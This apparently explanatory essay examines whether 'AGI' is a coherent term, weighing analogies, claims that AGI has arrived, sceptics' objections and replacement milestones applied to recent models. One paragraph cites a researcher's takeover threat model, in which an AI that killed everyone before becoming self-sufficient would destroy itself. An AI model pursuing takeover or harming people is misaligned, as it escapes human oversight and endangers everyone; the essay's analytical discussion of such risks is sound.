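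In *AGI Considered Harmful*, Milan published a correspondence with Andrew Conner that reaches the same view through the history of machinery. Conner imagines people in the nineteenth century looking forward to an "artificial general machine". Machines became far better than people at digging and bending metal and about as good at washing dishes, but they are so poor at handling cloth that people still do most of the work of making clothes. The question of when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks therefore has no sensible answer. Milan adds that almost everyone now says AGI is badly specified but still discusses when it will arrive.

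*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) defends the term by comparing it to "word processor". "Word processor" would be a hopeless scientific category, since typewriters also process words in a way and paid writers still do things that no machine can. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, because it took over a recognisable kind of office work. "AGI" could likewise name a technology by the jobs it changes.

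The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. "Word processor" is a clear term because people had the product in front of them when they learned it, and because the product had a specific group of workers to replace, the typing pool. No equivalent group has ever existed for work in general. If language models come to replace a specific kind of employee, people will probably name that product, and the name may not be "AGI".

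### Whether disagreement is a sign of arrival

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and takes the same disagreements as a sign that AGI is arriving. He compares AGI to the destination of a road trip. If the destination is vague, travellers will disagree more about whether they have arrived as they reach it.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, online by January 2025, makes an earlier version of the comparison using a holiday in New York. When the travellers are far from the city, they all agree on which plane tickets to buy. As the trip approaches, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and then which show and which seats. Once they are standing in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" no longer means anything to them.

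Irving and Toner both think we are at the edge of a vague region or already inside it, and the New York version also ends by calling for more precise terms. But Toner thinks the disagreement shows that the word has failed, while Irving treats it as evidence of how far AI has come.

Disagreement about whether general AI has arrived is weaker evidence of its arrival than it sounds. One reader mocked the argument by applying it to the Second Coming, saying that people disagree heavily about what it will look like, so it must be upon us. Another replied that this example supports the argument, since some churches teach that the Second Coming has already happened. But that reply helps the first reader's case, because people can disagree about whether something has arrived even when it hasn't.

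The more likely heated disagreement would be even if AGI were far off, the less it should raise our estimate that AGI is near. Suppose someone starts out thinking AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and expects heated disagreement in 90% of cases where it is near. If they expect it in only 10% of cases where AGI is far, seeing it should raise their estimate that AGI is near from 50% to 90% (0.45 ÷ 0.50). If they expect it in 60% of those cases, because people also quarrel over money, status and words, their estimate should rise only to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75).

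Irving's comparison is stronger if it concerns the disagreement over whether existing systems are already AGI, rather than the one over what "general intelligence" means. Researchers have disputed the meaning since at least 2007, so that dispute can't show that anything is near. But in 2007 nobody of note claimed that an existing system was already AGI, and now quite a few serious people do. The most natural explanation is that the systems have changed.

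Even so, the travellers in New York know how big the city is and can cross it in an afternoon, but nobody knows how long it takes to get from a model that meets the easiest definition of AGI to one that meets the hardest. Some of the disagreement about AI is also about future progress, such as whether models will soon learn on the job as employees do, and more careful naming won't settle that.

### Whether AGI is already here

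Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, the four San Diego academics who say that AGI has arrived, published their case in Nature in February 2026. They argue mostly about what the definition should leave out. As Johnson summarises their argument, general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or better-than-human ability, because no individual person has to meet those standards. It doesn't require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Errors don't rule it out, since people have false memories. It does require breadth across several domains and real competence within them.

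They then propose three tiers of evidence. The lowest is passing for human in conversation. Another group at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The second tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that the leading models had already met the lower two. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

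The standard is a fair corrective to tests that no single person could pass, but its weakness is that it removes requirements one at a time, whenever some intelligent person lacks the ability in question. Such a person usually has nearly all the other abilities. Hawking could not move, but he could study a new theory and still know it a month later. Pointing to a different person for each gap does not show that a system with several gaps at once is general. Chen and his co-authors also complain that industry demands "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people. The usual complaint about language models is the more modest one that after ten weeks in a job they may know no more than on the first day.

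According to one published reply, people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers designed the models and know the principle they run on. That difference seems irrelevant if "general" describes what a system can do. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token didn't let anyone work out in advance that it could program.

The novelist Sloan argues that "general" is the important word in the phrase, that language models are plainly general, and that anyone who starts distinguishing kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. He also has a political reason. Companies can keep asking for a bit more money and electricity as long as the goal keeps receding, so he thinks outsiders should announce that it has been reached and ask what the companies intend to do now. Yet he distinguishes two kinds of generality himself. He wrote that models in January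 2026 had a huge "immediate" generality but lacked the "eventual" generality of a diligent person working through puzzles they have never seen. The first is close to task coverage and the second to runtime learning, and the ARC-AGI-3 results have since narrowed the gap he described.

*AGI is Here*, written later that February about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, defines AGI as its author would have in 2018, as a system that can think, plan and achieve goals. The claim is reasonable by that standard. But the standard is easier to meet than Nilsson's, which is thirteen years older, so whether sceptics have moved the goalposts depends on which earlier standard is used for comparison.

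The sceptics, for their part, mostly accept that the models are broad and say that something essential is missing. They don't agree on what it is:

- *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* says that general intelligence means learning fast. Its example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned more than 2,500 times more slowly than a person. Over a month of matches, a good human player would find its weaknesses and start to win.
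- Participants in *Moving Goalposts* name continual learning, the ability to learn from few examples, and the judgement to pick promising research questions. A software developer there says that Claude Opus 4.5 could do perhaps half of the job and was useless at the other half.
- *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that current AI isn't AGI and admits to not knowing why. Memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight are all candidates, but each is debatable.

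The AlphaStar figure concerns learning by changing weights over a long training run. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly because it didn't have to learn that way. AI systems therefore no longer lack fast learning in general, but they may still lack the ability to learn quickly and retain what they learn.

Critics who admit that something is missing but hard to name are being honest, but the admission is also a sign that the term is of little use. A developer can fix, and a tester can test for, a specific failing such as "it can't remember last month's work", but neither can act on "it isn't AGI". The two camps would agree on most predictions about what a given model will do tomorrow, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about the definition.

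### What would replace it

Toner finds that people use "AGI" either to predict a turning point, after which things will be very different, or to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve. She recommends that people who mean the first name the development they expect to change things, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its power and chips. She recommends that people who mean the second say so directly, or use "superintelligence" if they need one word.

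Other replacements are in circulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Each replacement draws its line in a different place:

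| Replacement | What it would pick out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named abilities | Any system with the ability, even a narrow one | Which abilities matter |
| Powerful AI | Models above the best scientists in most fields | Which fields are relevant |
| Automated AI research | Systems that can build their successors without people | How much human help is too much |
| AI as adaptable as people | Systems that learn new work as people do | Which people, and over how long |
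| Self-sufficient AI | AI and robots that could carry on without us | Whether the last human workers are replaceable |
| Occupation milestone | Systems that beat top professionals in every desk job | How to test every occupation |

Only named abilities do much to distinguish today's systems. No current system has reached automated research, self-sufficiency or the occupation milestone, so for now these separate existing models no better than "AGI" did in 2002. They can still serve as forecasting targets. Goldfeder and colleagues' superhuman adaptable intelligence, a stricter version of the standard that AI be as adaptable as people, is also more useful as a target than for distinguishing systems. No single word could serve both purposes, because a buyer choosing between two models needs a list of abilities, while someone planning for mass unemployment needs a milestone.

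AI research can be automated to varying degrees before it is fully automated. METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, yet people still run the company's research. A milestone that requires full automation would miss all the partial automation that comes first, so a policymaker who cares about the speed of progress would do better to track that speed directly.

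In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a replacement in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died, which would require it to repair power stations, mine quartz, etch chips and build the robots for this work. Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what models could do. She expects AI companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can, and says that anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her.

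Cotra's dates show why concrete milestones are useful. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. The institute's median expert, assuming the occupation milestone comes this century, expects it in 2050, and the median for its superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) is 2047. Self-sufficient AI wouldn't need to beat the best divorce lawyers, so the forecasts don't strictly conflict. But it would need to do a great deal of engineering and science, and all of the physical work that the occupation milestone leaves out, so Cotra and the typical expert very probably expect different things from the next ten years. If both had been asked only about AGI, their disagreement could have been mistaken for a difference in definitions.

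Precise terms also have problems. The word "every" in the occupation milestone means that a single occupation can delay it. If there were 400 such occupations, a system that beat the top professionals in 399 of them would have transformed the economy without reaching the milestone. The word "can" is ambiguous. One participant in a discussion of Toner's essay asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but people in the Stone Age had much the same brains and lacked the surroundings, and even now no one could do it alone in a room with a notepad. Likewise, a model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because it lacks the tools, records and colleagues that a person in the same job would have.

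### Three replacements applied to Claude Fable 5.2

People can't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is AGI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

Learning an unfamiliar game from scratch at runtime is a first example of a named ability, and Fable has it. It scored 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and even its lower score with the standard harness is far above any score from the spring of 2026.

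Fable clearly fails the occupation milestone. It matched or beat the hired professionals on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and they were not selected for being in the top tenth of their fields. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable and Astra lead its index of general capability.

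It is not yet known whether Fable is as adaptable as people. The games suggest that it picks up new rules about as quickly as a person does. But a game takes minutes, and Fable has not been tested on the benchmarks that measure learning over a long series of tasks. Hong's result doesn't settle the question either, because an employee can fall short by doing poor work from the first day as well as by failing to improve.

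So Fable passes one test, fails another and has not properly taken the third, and "almost AGI" summarizes that fairly only for someone who already knows the details. The third test is the one that more evidence could settle fairly soon. An employer could give Fable and several new recruits the same job for ten weeks, let all of them keep notes, and compare how much each improved between the first week and the last. A second copy of Fable, with its notes erased every evening, would serve as the control, as in the tests by Asawa and colleagues.
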